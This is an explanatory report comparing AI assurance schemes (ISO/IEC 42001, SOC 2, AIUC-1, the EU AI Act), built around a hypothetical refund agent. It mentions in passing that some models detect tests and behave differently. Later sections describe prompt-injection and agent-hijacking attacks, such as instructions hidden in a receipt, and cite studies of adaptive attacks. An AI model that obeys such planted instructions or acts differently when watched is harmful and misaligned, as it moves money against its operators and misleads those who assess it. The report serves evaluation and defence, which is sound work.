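The auditor records each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence for it. *Major nonconformity*, a page from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the ISO/IEC definition of a major nonconformity as one that affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. Significant doubt about process control can qualify, as can several minor nonconformities that point to the same systemic failure. At the retailer, one missed daily log review would probably be minor, while an approval queue that released payments automatically when nobody answered within an hour would probably be major.

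The definition leaves room for argument because companies set different intended results. A comment that European Accreditation published on the grading rules makes this point about organisations of similar size in the same sector. A retailer whose main stated objective is fast refunds might argue that a few bypassed approvals are minor, while one that has promised strict control of payments would find that harder to argue.

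LRQA delays approval after a major nonconformity and returns for a follow-up audit. After a minor one, it issues the certificate once the company has submitted its planned corrective action, then checks the result at the next visit. A newly certified company can therefore still have known weaknesses to fix. The auditor may not suggest the cause or the solution, because that would be consultancy, so the company has to analyse the cause itself.

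Someone who did not take part in the audit then makes the certification decision, which protects against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client. The decision-maker can ask the audit team for clarification but relies mainly on its report, and so is unlikely to catch a problem that the team missed on site.

### Surveillance and renewal

The certificate lasts three years. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between certification and renewal, with the first no later than twelve months after the certification decision. LRQA normally visits every six months. A surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit, according to Tamura, and auditors often sample the controls instead of covering all of them. At LRQA, a major nonconformity leads to a special visit, normally within three months, which is also the first step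 towards suspending the certificate. The renewal audit in the third year resembles another stage 2 audit and includes a review of how the system performed over all three years.

An agent can change a lot between audit visits. The certification contract must require the client to promptly report anything that may affect its ability to meet the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists examples, including changes in ownership, key staff, sites, and scope, and major changes to the management system and its processes. If the vendor replaces the model behind the refund agent, the retailer could reasonably conclude that none of these examples applies, even if the new model handles payment instructions differently.

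### What the certificate claims

By issuing the certificate, the certifier attests that the company's AI management system, within the stated scope, conformed to ISO/IEC 42001 at the time of the assessment. The certificate does not cover how the refund agent behaves. It also does not establish that the retailer obeys the law, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 expressly distinguishes a certification audit from a legal compliance audit.

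According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, however, a product certification scheme under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, can use the management-system certificate to avoid duplicate tests. The insurance rules in the final draft also distinguish between the organisation and its products. Certifiers must have cover for damage that results from a client's failure to meet its organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001, and a note adds that this is not product liability.

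### How a SOC 2 report differs

For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against the Trust Services Criteria, which the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* explains that a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively.

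| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 1 report | SOC 2 Type 2 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who issues it | A certification body | An independent accountant | An independent accountant |
| Subject | The AI management system within the declared scope | The design of the controls in the company's description | The design and operation of those controls |
| Time | Valid for three years, subject to surveillance | A single date | A past period, often a year |
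| What a customer can read | The certificate and its scope | The opinion and the description | The opinion, the description, and the tests with their results |

If the retailer opened the approval desk yesterday, it could still get a favourable Type 1 opinion on the desk's design. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would sample payments from the whole period and look for evidence that an employee had approved each one.

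A Type 2 report also contains more information than an ISO certificate. ANS (2025), a British provider of managed IT services, published a report of more than 140 pages on the year to July 2025. It includes a section for management's response to testing exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work as described. A customer can read about an exception and decide how much it matters. LRQA, by contrast, keeps its audit reports confidential unless the client agrees to release them or the accreditation body requires it.

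A long report can still leave out the control that a customer cares about. The report from CDCK (2026), the company behind the Discourse forum software, covers only the security criteria. For the refund agent, a customer would also want the processing integrity criteria, which cover whether processing is accurate and authorised. The accountant's opinion on CDCK concerns "reasonable assurance" that the company achieved its service commitments and system requirements. If the refund vendor never promised that large payments would wait for approval, the accountant might have no reason to test whether they do. The period covered by CDCK's report also ended on 31 May 2026, so the report gives a customer no evidence about any agent the company introduced in June.

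### The SOC 2 revision of 2026

In October 2026 the AICPA opened a draft revision of the Trust Services Criteria for comment until 15 January 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft merges overlapping criteria, drops some and adds others. It also has new "points of focus" on AI, including governance, model monitoring, data poisoning, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms may adopt them earlier.

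One of the new points, on prompt manipulation, applies directly to the refund agent. A customer who is owed nothing might write a message that persuades the agent to issue two refunds of $200, neither of which needs approval. An accountant following the draft would have a reason to ask how the vendor guards against this. Umesh does not list human approval of an agent's actions as a separate topic, although the topic of automated decisions could lead an accountant to ask about it.

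Points of focus are more like the guidance in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 than the standard's requirements. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point, and that the company and the auditor should ask whether the controls materially meet the criteria. If the AICPA keeps this approach, a company could receive a clean opinion without a specific control for each AI risk in the new text.

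Much depends on whether the examination covers the agent. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists management's description of the system among the places where AI may need attention, and tells accountants to consider when AI is relevant to the engagement. ANS and CDCK both wrote their descriptions under criteria dating from 2018. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in November that the AICPA had also proposed updating those criteria. The AICPA is piloting a separate certification for AI systems and agents, which Journal of Accountancy expects to launch fully in early 2027.

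### How much a sample can reveal

Neither kind of auditor normally reads every record. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls for "appropriate sampling" without setting a sample size, and requires the auditor to tell the client that a sample leaves some uncertainty. LRQA warns clients that problems may exist even where its auditors found none.

The size of that uncertainty is easy to calculate. Suppose the retailer's desk produced 10,000 approval records in a year, and that nobody really reviewed 1% of them. That is 100 payments, worth more than $20,000 in total because each exceeds $200. The auditor draws 25 records at random and always recognises a bad one. Each record has a 99% chance of being good, so the chance that all 25 are good is 0.99^25, or about 78%. The auditor finds at least one bad record with probability 1 − 0.99^25, about 22%. To raise this to 95%, the auditor needs about 299 records. (The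 exact figure is about 294, because an auditor doesn't draw the same record twice.)

An auditor may not recognise every bad record in a sample. If a share *p* of the records is bad and the auditor recognises a bad one with probability *r*, the auditor will find at least one in a sample of *n* records with probability of about 1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*.

| Share never really reviewed | How often the auditor recognises a bad record | Chance with 25 records | Chance with 299 records |
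| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Always | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | Always | 22% | 95% |
| 1% | One time in ten | 2.5% | 26% |
| 1% | Never | 0% | 0% |

The situation in the last row could realistically occur with human approval. The log records a name, time and decision whether or not the employee read the request before clicking "approve". An auditor who read all 10,000 records therefore couldn't tell from those fields alone which requests were approved without being read.

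A good auditor can improve on these odds when the log contains more detail, for instance by picking out approvals that took two seconds or came in the middle of the night. The odds get worse if the company chooses which records to hand over.

### What these audits are good at finding

By the same arithmetic, an ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 audit is well suited to finding a process that is missing or widely ignored. If the supervisor has never reviewed the refund log, the failure rate is 100%, and asking for the sign-off from any one day will reveal it. If a tenth of the approvals lack a reviewer's name, a sample of 25 will very probably include at least one of them. A missing or ignored process may be the most serious problem at a company that connected an agent to its payment system in a hurry.

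The audits also make it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is responsible. Stage 1 includes a review of key roles and responsibilities, and in stage 2 the auditor meets the people who own the controls, so the retailer has to name someone for the $200 rule. LRQA expects at least one internal audit and one management review by then, so managers must have looked at the system before an outsider does. When the auditor finds a nonconformity, the company has to explain its cause and correct it, and the auditor comes back to check. A supervisor who knows that someone will ask for the log reviews next year has a reason to do them, even if the auditor cannot tell how carefully they were done.

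## How do certification schemes for AI agents test the agents?

AIUC-1, the private certification scheme for AI agents, requires someone to test the agent itself, whereas an auditor can finish an ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 engagement at the retailer without sending the refund agent a message. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the scheme in 2025 as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, examines how the scheme works and who profits from it, and contains much of the public criticism.

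### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 has six areas. Some concern what the agent does, and others mostly concern the company behind it.

| Area | Main concern | A question it raises about the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and privacy | Leaks of personal or confidential data | Can one customer get the agent to reveal another's order? |
| Security | Attacks on the agent | Can a customer trigger a payment by posing as a manager? |
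| Safety | Harmful or unsuitable output | Does the agent give dangerous advice about a faulty product? |
| Reliability | Invented facts and unsafe tool calls | Does the agent refund an order that doesn't exist? |
| Accountability | Responsibilities, records and plans for failures | Who acts when the agent pays the wrong person? |
| Society | Misuse for cyberattacks or mass harm | Can someone use the agent to write malicious code? |

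In the third quarter of 2026 the standard reportedly had 51 requirements, divided into 130 controls, half of them mandatory. The software vendor Aguardic counted 49 requirements in an earlier version. All seven requirements on data and privacy were mandatory in that version, but only some of the nine on security were. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so a buyer needs to know which version a certificate refers to. The version also matters for OWASP's lists, to which AIUC has mapped its controls.

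Mandatory controls benefit the buyer because they leave the vendor less room than ISO/IEC 42001 does to argue that a control is unnecessary. Two certified agents may still differ in how many optional controls they meet.

Not every mandatory control leads to a test. Aguardic separates requirements that software can enforce from those that only call for the right documents and processes. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the safety and society areas, because documentation alone can satisfy some of their requirements on matters of judgement. For example, the society controls require a company to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. A vendor could meet such a control by describing its model supplier's existing guardrails, without anyone having to try to get past them.

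### From scoping to certificate

A company with several agents first chooses which one to have audited. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to perform these audits, advises starting with the riskiest, meaning the one with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if it fails. This is only advice, so a vendor could start with its safest agent.

AIUC's own team then carries out a gap assessment. It gathers the company's policies, technical documentation, and descriptions of safeguards and testing procedures, compares them with the standard, and works with the company to close the gaps. Schellman says the whole process takes around four to eight weeks for most organisations. For ISO/IEC 42001, the wait between the two audit stages alone can be longer than that.

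AIUC helps companies prepare for a certificate that AIUC itself issues. An ISO certifier could not do this, because it is not allowed to act as a consultant to its clients. The help may well produce safer agents, since a startup that has never run an adversarial test will learn more from a team that runs them every week than from a list of failures. But it also gives AIUC a stake in the result, because a failed test would reflect badly on AIUC's preparation of the client.

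Different organisations do the two remaining parts of the work. The accredited auditor examines the company's operations. BSI, Britain's national standards body and also a certifier, checks governance, policies, processes and operational controls in what it calls the "Operational Controls Audit". The accounting firm Sensiba describes a more technical audit, in which the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs before the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Sensiba sells these audits, so its claim that no other certification requires as much deserves some caution. Still, an auditor learns more about the $200 payment limit from the code that holds larger payments than from the refund policy.

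AIUC conducts the technical tests, according to Zeltser. A tester sends the agent a prompt designed to cause a particular failure and checks the reply and any tool calls. For the refund agent, one prompt might request $250 and insist that a supervisor has already approved it. Another might ask for two refunds of $125 on the same order. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by the customer-service software company Fin, lists unsafe tool calls and weak controls on escalation (handing a case to a person) among the risks that matter for agents like this.

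Published test counts vary. *AIUC-1 Explained*, from Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, cites more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios based on real events. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 technical tests of its agent aIQ Capture, including tests for hallucinations (invented facts), high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection (slipping instructions to a model inside the text it reads). The two figures are compatible if AIUC selects scenarios to suit the agent. aIQ Capture interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and collects their expertise for use elsewhere, so many scenarios about payments or databases would not apply to it.

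KPMG's certificate clearly covers only one named agent, so a reader will not mistake it for a judgement on every AI tool the firm uses. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli was also accurate about its limits, telling CFO Dive that the certification "is evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk or give immunity from it.

After certification, AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for audit firms and had its own agents certified in May, likewise reported that its agents' behaviour would be tested at least quarterly. This is an advantage over an annual ISO surveillance visit, which may not involve the agent. But a vendor that replaces its model the day after a retest could run the new model for three months before AIUC tests it. Zeltser also warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A customer who wants to know how the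 agent behaves now should ask for the latest quarterly results.

If the vendor holds the certificate, these tests do not cover the retailer's approval desk. They can show that the agent puts a $250 request in the queue, but not that the retailer's employee reads it.

### The arrangement with the accountants

AIUC owns the AIUC-1 scheme and accredits its auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers can instead seek accreditation from bodies such as ANAB, which did not help write the standard and do not sell the certificates. By late 2026, AIUC's list of auditors included Schellman and several firms that had joined more recently. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation. All of them are established firms with reputations to lose, but they need AIUC's approval to perform AIUC-1 audits.

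The American accountants' institute, AICPA, announced a joint offering with AIUC on 18 October 2026, according to its *Audit & Assurance* page, ten days before it announced its SOC 2 revision. The offering, still a pilot, combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

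Combining a SOC 2 examination with adversarial prompts makes sense because each covers something the other leaves out. The examination could show that the refund vendor lets former employees keep their passwords, which no conversation with the agent would reveal. Testers using adversarial prompts could find that the agent accepts anyone's claim to be a supervisor, which an accountant sampling records would probably miss. Accountants who perform SOC 2 examinations must also follow their profession's rules on independence from the client.

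Those rules apply to the accountant, not to AIUC, which still writes one of the two sets of criteria. The accountant can therefore fairly be called independent of the vendor, but the word fits the whole arrangement less well.

### Who profits when an agent passes?

Zeltser raises two problems that AIUC-1 shares with SOC 2. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools, data flows and settings to include. The refund vendor could submit a version of its agent that answers questions about refunds but has no access to the payment system. That version could not make an unauthorised payment, but a retailer that bought the full version could easily believe the certificate applied to it. Zeltser recommends checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and treating a vague phrase such as "the agent"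 as a warning.

The vendor also chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and some have already damaged confidence in SOC reports by promising fast and easy audits. An AIUC-1 auditor has the same incentive to be lenient when reviewing evidence, but cannot change the result of a technical test that AIUC runs.

The remaining criticism, which Zeltser considers the most consequential, is about AIUC itself. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares AIUC to credit-rating agencies, which collect fees from the companies whose debt they rate, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. With a stricter test, AIUC would collect less in certification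 fees and have fewer insurance customers.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason not to certify unsafe agents, because it would bear the losses directly if it insured them. There is some historical support for this idea. In the 1890s, fire insurers lost money when faulty wiring burned down insured buildings, so they helped pay for the electrical tests in Chicago that grew into Underwriters Laboratories.

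Whether the reply works depends on who pays the claims. Zeltser writes that AIUC sells the insurance, but a company can sell insurance without bearing the losses. Suppose the refund vendor pays a premium of $50,000, and its agent then causes a $1 million loss that the policy covers. If AIUC is the insurer, it has collected $50,000 and owes $1 million, so it has a strong reason to test carefully. If AIUC sells the policy for another insurer at a 20% commission, it keeps $10,000 and the other insurer owes the $1 million. The loss would then hurt AIUC only indirectly, for example if the insurer stopped working with it, or had agreed to share profits with it and now had none to share.

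AIUC seems unable to cover the largest risks alone. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company raised $40 million, and that part of its premise is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. One claim of that size would be five times the money raised, so an insurer or reinsurer with more capital would have to back any policy that covered it. That outside insurer would have its own reason to examine AIUC's tests, and its scrutiny could be a better safeguard than AIUC's own exposure to losses.

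Even an insurer that bears every loss its policy covers has no financial reason to care about other losses, and Neely points out that policies have exclusions. If the refund agent wrongly turns down thousands of small requests and no customer sues, the customers lose money and the insurer pays nothing. The incentive also works slowly, because fees and premiums arrive this year while claims may come several years later. A buyer can resolve part of the uncertainty by asking for the policy, which will show the insurer, the limit and the exclusions.

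Because of the conflict of interest, outsiders need enough detail to check AIUC's results, including the scope, the number of tests of each kind and the number of failures. The conflict does not mean that the results are wrong, and no evidence has emerged that AIUC has passed agents that should have failed.

### Schemes that judge documents or messages

Other schemes for AI have similar names and logos but involve much less testing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that Sensiba lists among AIUC-1's developers, runs STAR for AI. At level 1, a company answers a long questionnaire based on the Alliance's catalogue of AI controls and posts its answers in a public registry. This is a first-party declaration, although the Alliance also offers automated scoring of the answers. Level 2 adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside certifier. A company can therefore reach level 2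 without anyone testing its agent, because the questionnaire relies on the company's word and the ISO audit examines its management system. Publishing the answers has some value, because customers can compare them with what the product does and hold the company to them.

IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, runs CertifAIEd, which assesses AI systems against ethical criteria covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor decides which criteria apply to the product and examines the company's evidence. That evidence may include tests, such as a comparison of error rates between groups of customers, but the assessor mainly judges what the company has documented. The scheme could reveal that the refund agent treats some customers unfairly, which a security test might miss. IEEE also offers a CertifAIEd credential for individuals, so the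 name on a company's website may refer to an employee's training rather than a certified product.

Automated conformance tests involve running software and hardly any reading. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) publish a test suite for it. A similar kit exists for A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for messages between agents. Google introduced A2A in 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. The test program acts as the other party in the exchange. It might send the refund vendor's payment server a valid request, then one with a missing field, and compare each response with what the specification requires. A developer can run the whole suite after every change to the code, which is more often than a human auditor could repeat the checks.

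The result is precise but covers only communication, so a faulty agent and a careful one may both get a perfect score. MCP's recommendation that a person be able to refuse a tool call is especially hard to test this way, because the test program can check the messages but not what appears on the user's screen.

| Scheme | What it judges | Could the refund agent pass without a $250 trial? |
| --- | --- | --- |
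| AIUC-1 | Documents, operations and behaviour | Unlikely, if the scope includes the payment tool |
| STAR for AI, level 1 | The company's written answers | Yes |
| STAR for AI, level 2 | Written answers and the management system | Yes |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Mainly documented evidence on ethics | Yes |
| MCP and A2A test suites | Message formats and responses | Yes |

### What a clean test result proves

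Even if AIUC ran 5,000 tests on the refund agent and the agent passed every one, the tests could easily have missed a rare failure.

The arithmetic is the same as for an auditor's sample of approval records. If the tests are independent and the agent fails each one with probability *p*, it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 5,000 tests, it is 0.06%. If the true rate were higher, 5,000 tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

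| Independent tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows in 10,000 actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | About 300 |
| 900 | 0.33% | About 33 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | About 6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But if the refund agent took 10,000 actions a day and six of them were wrongful refunds of $200, the retailer would lose $1,200 a day, or about $438,000 a year, even though the agent had passed all 5,000 tests. None of those refunds would go to the approval desk, because none exceeds the limit.

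The real bound can be higher than the one the simple formula gives, partly because a total usually combines different kinds of test. If 900 tests were divided equally among four subjects, each would have 225, and a perfect score on prompt injection would only support a bound of about 1.3% for that subject. The total also has to be reported with the number of failures, because failures raise the bound. A single failure in 5,000 tests raises it from 0.06% to about 0.09%, and a scheme that allows a few failures can still issue a certificate.

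Tests may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the testers write 50 different attacks and make 100 small variations of each, for 5,000 prompts in total. An agent that resists one version of an attack will probably resist the other 99, so the evidence may amount to little more than 50 tests. If the variations add no information at all, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%, rather than 0.06%. Unnoticed failures also raise the bound. Even if all 5,000 tests are independent, it doubles to 0.12% if the person or program grading the results detects only half of the failures.

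The formula describes the agent's failure rate only on cases like those in the test, and real customers may send different ones. They attach photographs, switch languages and mention three orders in one message. However, adversarial prompts are harder than most customers' messages, so an agent that fails 0.06% of them may fail less often in normal use. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which would make a clean result less informative about normal use.

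Attackers can try more than once, which changes the calculation again. If each attempt had an independent 0.06% chance of success, an attacker who sent 1,000 messages would have a 45% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 messages would raise it to 95%. A script can send that many in a day unless the vendor limits them. If the attacker also learns from each refusal, the chance of success per attempt could rise above 0.06%.

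### When the attacker adapts

In January 2025, NIST showed how much this can matter in an early study of agent hijacking. In a hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the agent reads while doing a legitimate job. For the refund agent, the material could be a photographed receipt with an instruction in small print to pay another account.

The US AI Safety Institute, the NIST unit that later became CAISI, ran the study. It used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles tasks such as email and scheduling while an attacker tries to divert it. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers then developed new attacks against this model, refining them on some tasks and measuring their success on others. The best new attack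 succeeded 81% of the time. Because the model was the same in both cases, the 11% mostly reflected how poorly the old attacks suited it.

NIST also repeated attacks, since a real attacker can try more than once. With 25 attempts at each task, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The 80% figure therefore indicates that the agent resisted some malicious tasks fairly consistently and gave in to others, so an average across tasks can hide the result for the task that matters most to a particular company. A retailer, for example, would care far more about an attack that moves money than about one that sends a trivial email.

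Later work found the same weakness in defences designed to stop such attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules. The original tests had used fixed collections of attacks, and the reported success rates for attackers were near zero for most of the defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

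*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3.3%, succeeded. A company could present that as a 97% pass rate, but most of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. This is to be expected, because with a 3.3% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 97%.

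The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks for much longer. The results still matter for interpreting an AIUC-1 certificate, because how well it indicates resistance to attackers depends on how the testers worked. Running a fixed list of scenarios measures resistance to known attacks, but testers come closer to measuring how an agent would withstand a determined thief if they read its replies, revise their prompts and try again. AIUC's quarterly updates should keep its list current, but an attacker can revise a prompt in minutes.

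A buyer could therefore ask AIUC how many times its testers attempted each harmful action, whether they could adapt after a refusal, and how many attempts it took before one worked. For the refund agent, the most useful answers would be about payments below $200, because the approval desk never sees those requests. A tester who talks the agent into one undeserved refund that small has found a method that others can repeat.

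## When does a law or sector rule require an outside assessor?

The refund vendor can sell its agent in the EU without hiring AIUC or any other assessor. The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by what people use them for, not by how freely they act, and it requires an outside assessment for only a few uses. US law requires even less. Older industry rules vary. An AI system that diagnoses patients usually needs outside approval, while one that trades shares usually does not.

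### The EU AI Act's two routes

The Act reserves most of its requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law already requires an outside assessment, as it does for many medical devices and lifts. The second covers uses in eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration and justice.

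Customer-service agents normally belong to neither group. Nannini and colleagues list transparency and data-protection duties for them, and treat them as high-risk only if they are part of credit or insurance decisions. The refund vendor must make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, but the Act does not require it to show anyone that the $200 limit works. A recruitment agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, even if it never handles money.

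The Act has two assessment procedures for high-risk systems. Annex VI describes "internal control", in which the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) does the assessment itself. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares the system's technical documentation with the legal requirements, and checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. ISO calls this a first-party assessment.

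The Annex VII procedure uses a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state. The notified body approves the provider's quality management system, examines the technical documentation and issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for Annex III systems. It then carries out periodic audits.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets out which assessment procedure applies. In seven of the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III, providers assess their own systems, which the Act calls internal control. In biometrics, a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, or a public authority if the system is for a police, immigration or asylum agency. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that the product's own law requires, and the assessor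 also checks the AI Act's requirements.

| What the AI system does | Status under the AI Act | Does the Act require an outside assessor? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handles refunds | Transparency duties only | No |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk (employment) | No |
| Decides who gets a loan | High-risk (essential services) | No |
| Recognises faces in a crowd | High-risk (biometrics), where the use is legal | Yes, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or substitute specifications |
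| Diagnoses disease from scans | High-risk (regulated product) | Yes, as part of the medical-device assessment |

Few systems need a notified body because, according to the Act's preamble, existing certifiers are experienced in product safety and AI poses different risks. Legislators therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III areas without a new Act.

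These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### When a notified body may test the system

A notified body starts by reviewing documents. Where relevant, it gets full access to the provider's training and testing data. It may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model, including its parameters, only after every other reasonable means of checking has proved insufficient and it has given reasons for its request. It may also run extra tests during later audits.

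Suppose a shop buys a security agent that recognises banned customers by their faces and alerts the guards. The provider's test report covers only sharp, well-lit photographs. An attentive notified body would ask for tests in dim light or run its own, but one that accepted the report could issue the certificate without operating the agent. The amount of testing therefore depends on how easily the notified body is satisfied, and the provider chooses and pays that body.

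Restricting access to the model matters less for agents than it may seem. To check whether an agent waits for approval, an assessor needs to run it with its tools connected. This counts as a test and does not require the model's parameters. The parameters would help more with other questions, such as whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

The procedures in Annex VI and Annex VII also don't include a check at the customer's premises, even though human oversight depends partly on the customer. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, partly through features in the product and partly through measures the customer must put in place. Article 26 requires the customer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even if the refund agent were high-risk, the retailer's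 approval desk would therefore go unexamined, as it does when the vendor holds an AIUC-1 certificate.

A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count. It is hard to tell when an agent has been substantially modified, because it can accumulate memories and change its behaviour without anyone editing the software. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This is legal analysis, not a ruling, but a provider would struggle to rebut it.

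### How harmonised standards change the burden of proof

Article 14 requires effective oversight but gives no test for it. European standards are supposed to supply the detail, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them for the Act at the Commission's request. A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows it is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. Providers may meet the law in another way, but they must then show that they comply.

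Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves, under a procedure called internal control, only if a harmonised standard or a substitute from the Commission exists. These standards are delayed, so for now the providers need an outside assessor.

The quality-management draft, prEN 18286, has advanced furthest. In January 2026 it completed its public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies and the public comment. The draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, had not reached that stage when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote.

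The draft standards only partly cover agents. The risk-management draft requires providers to take a system's autonomy into account, and the oversight and cybersecurity drafts address subjects important to agents. But much of the recent research on attacks against agents, including OWASP's list of ten risks, came too late for the cybersecurity draft. The Future Society, a non-profit, said the standards would "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". By early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Most of the drafts were still confidential, so Nannini and colleagues used the Act itself to infer much of what the standards would require. The final texts may therefore cover agents better or worse than they expected.

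prEN 18286 has a further problem, which better drafting alone may not solve. The AI Act needs a quality system that makes each high-risk product meet the law, so the standard has to set requirements about the product as well as the company. A management-system certificate would not vouch for any one product, and a product certificate does not suit a standard whose clauses mostly concern the company. Annex VII avoids the difficulty by requiring the notified body to assess both the quality system and the product's documentation. A provider on the internal-control route has no such outside check, and a customer who sees a prEN 18286 certificate from a commercial certifier might wrongly take it as proof that the agent complies with Article 14.

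### American bills and the laws that passed

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys the alternatives under discussion, including state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. It supports outside assessment in principle because this can reduce conflicts of interest. But a legal duty to hire an assessor would not fix a problem the paper warns about, which is that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure.

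Many of the bills rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI systems under state rules and, in some versions, hold a state licence. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted the idea. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a scheme in which companies would volunteer for assessment and receive some legal protection in return. The protection gives companies a reason to take part, but makes a careless assessment more harmful, since an injured customer might find it harder to sue a company that had passed.

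California's first attempt at a law on third-party AI assessments, SB 813, stalled in 2025. In June 2026 its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to align a new version with AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom later signed both. SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Companies still decide whether to buy an assessment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

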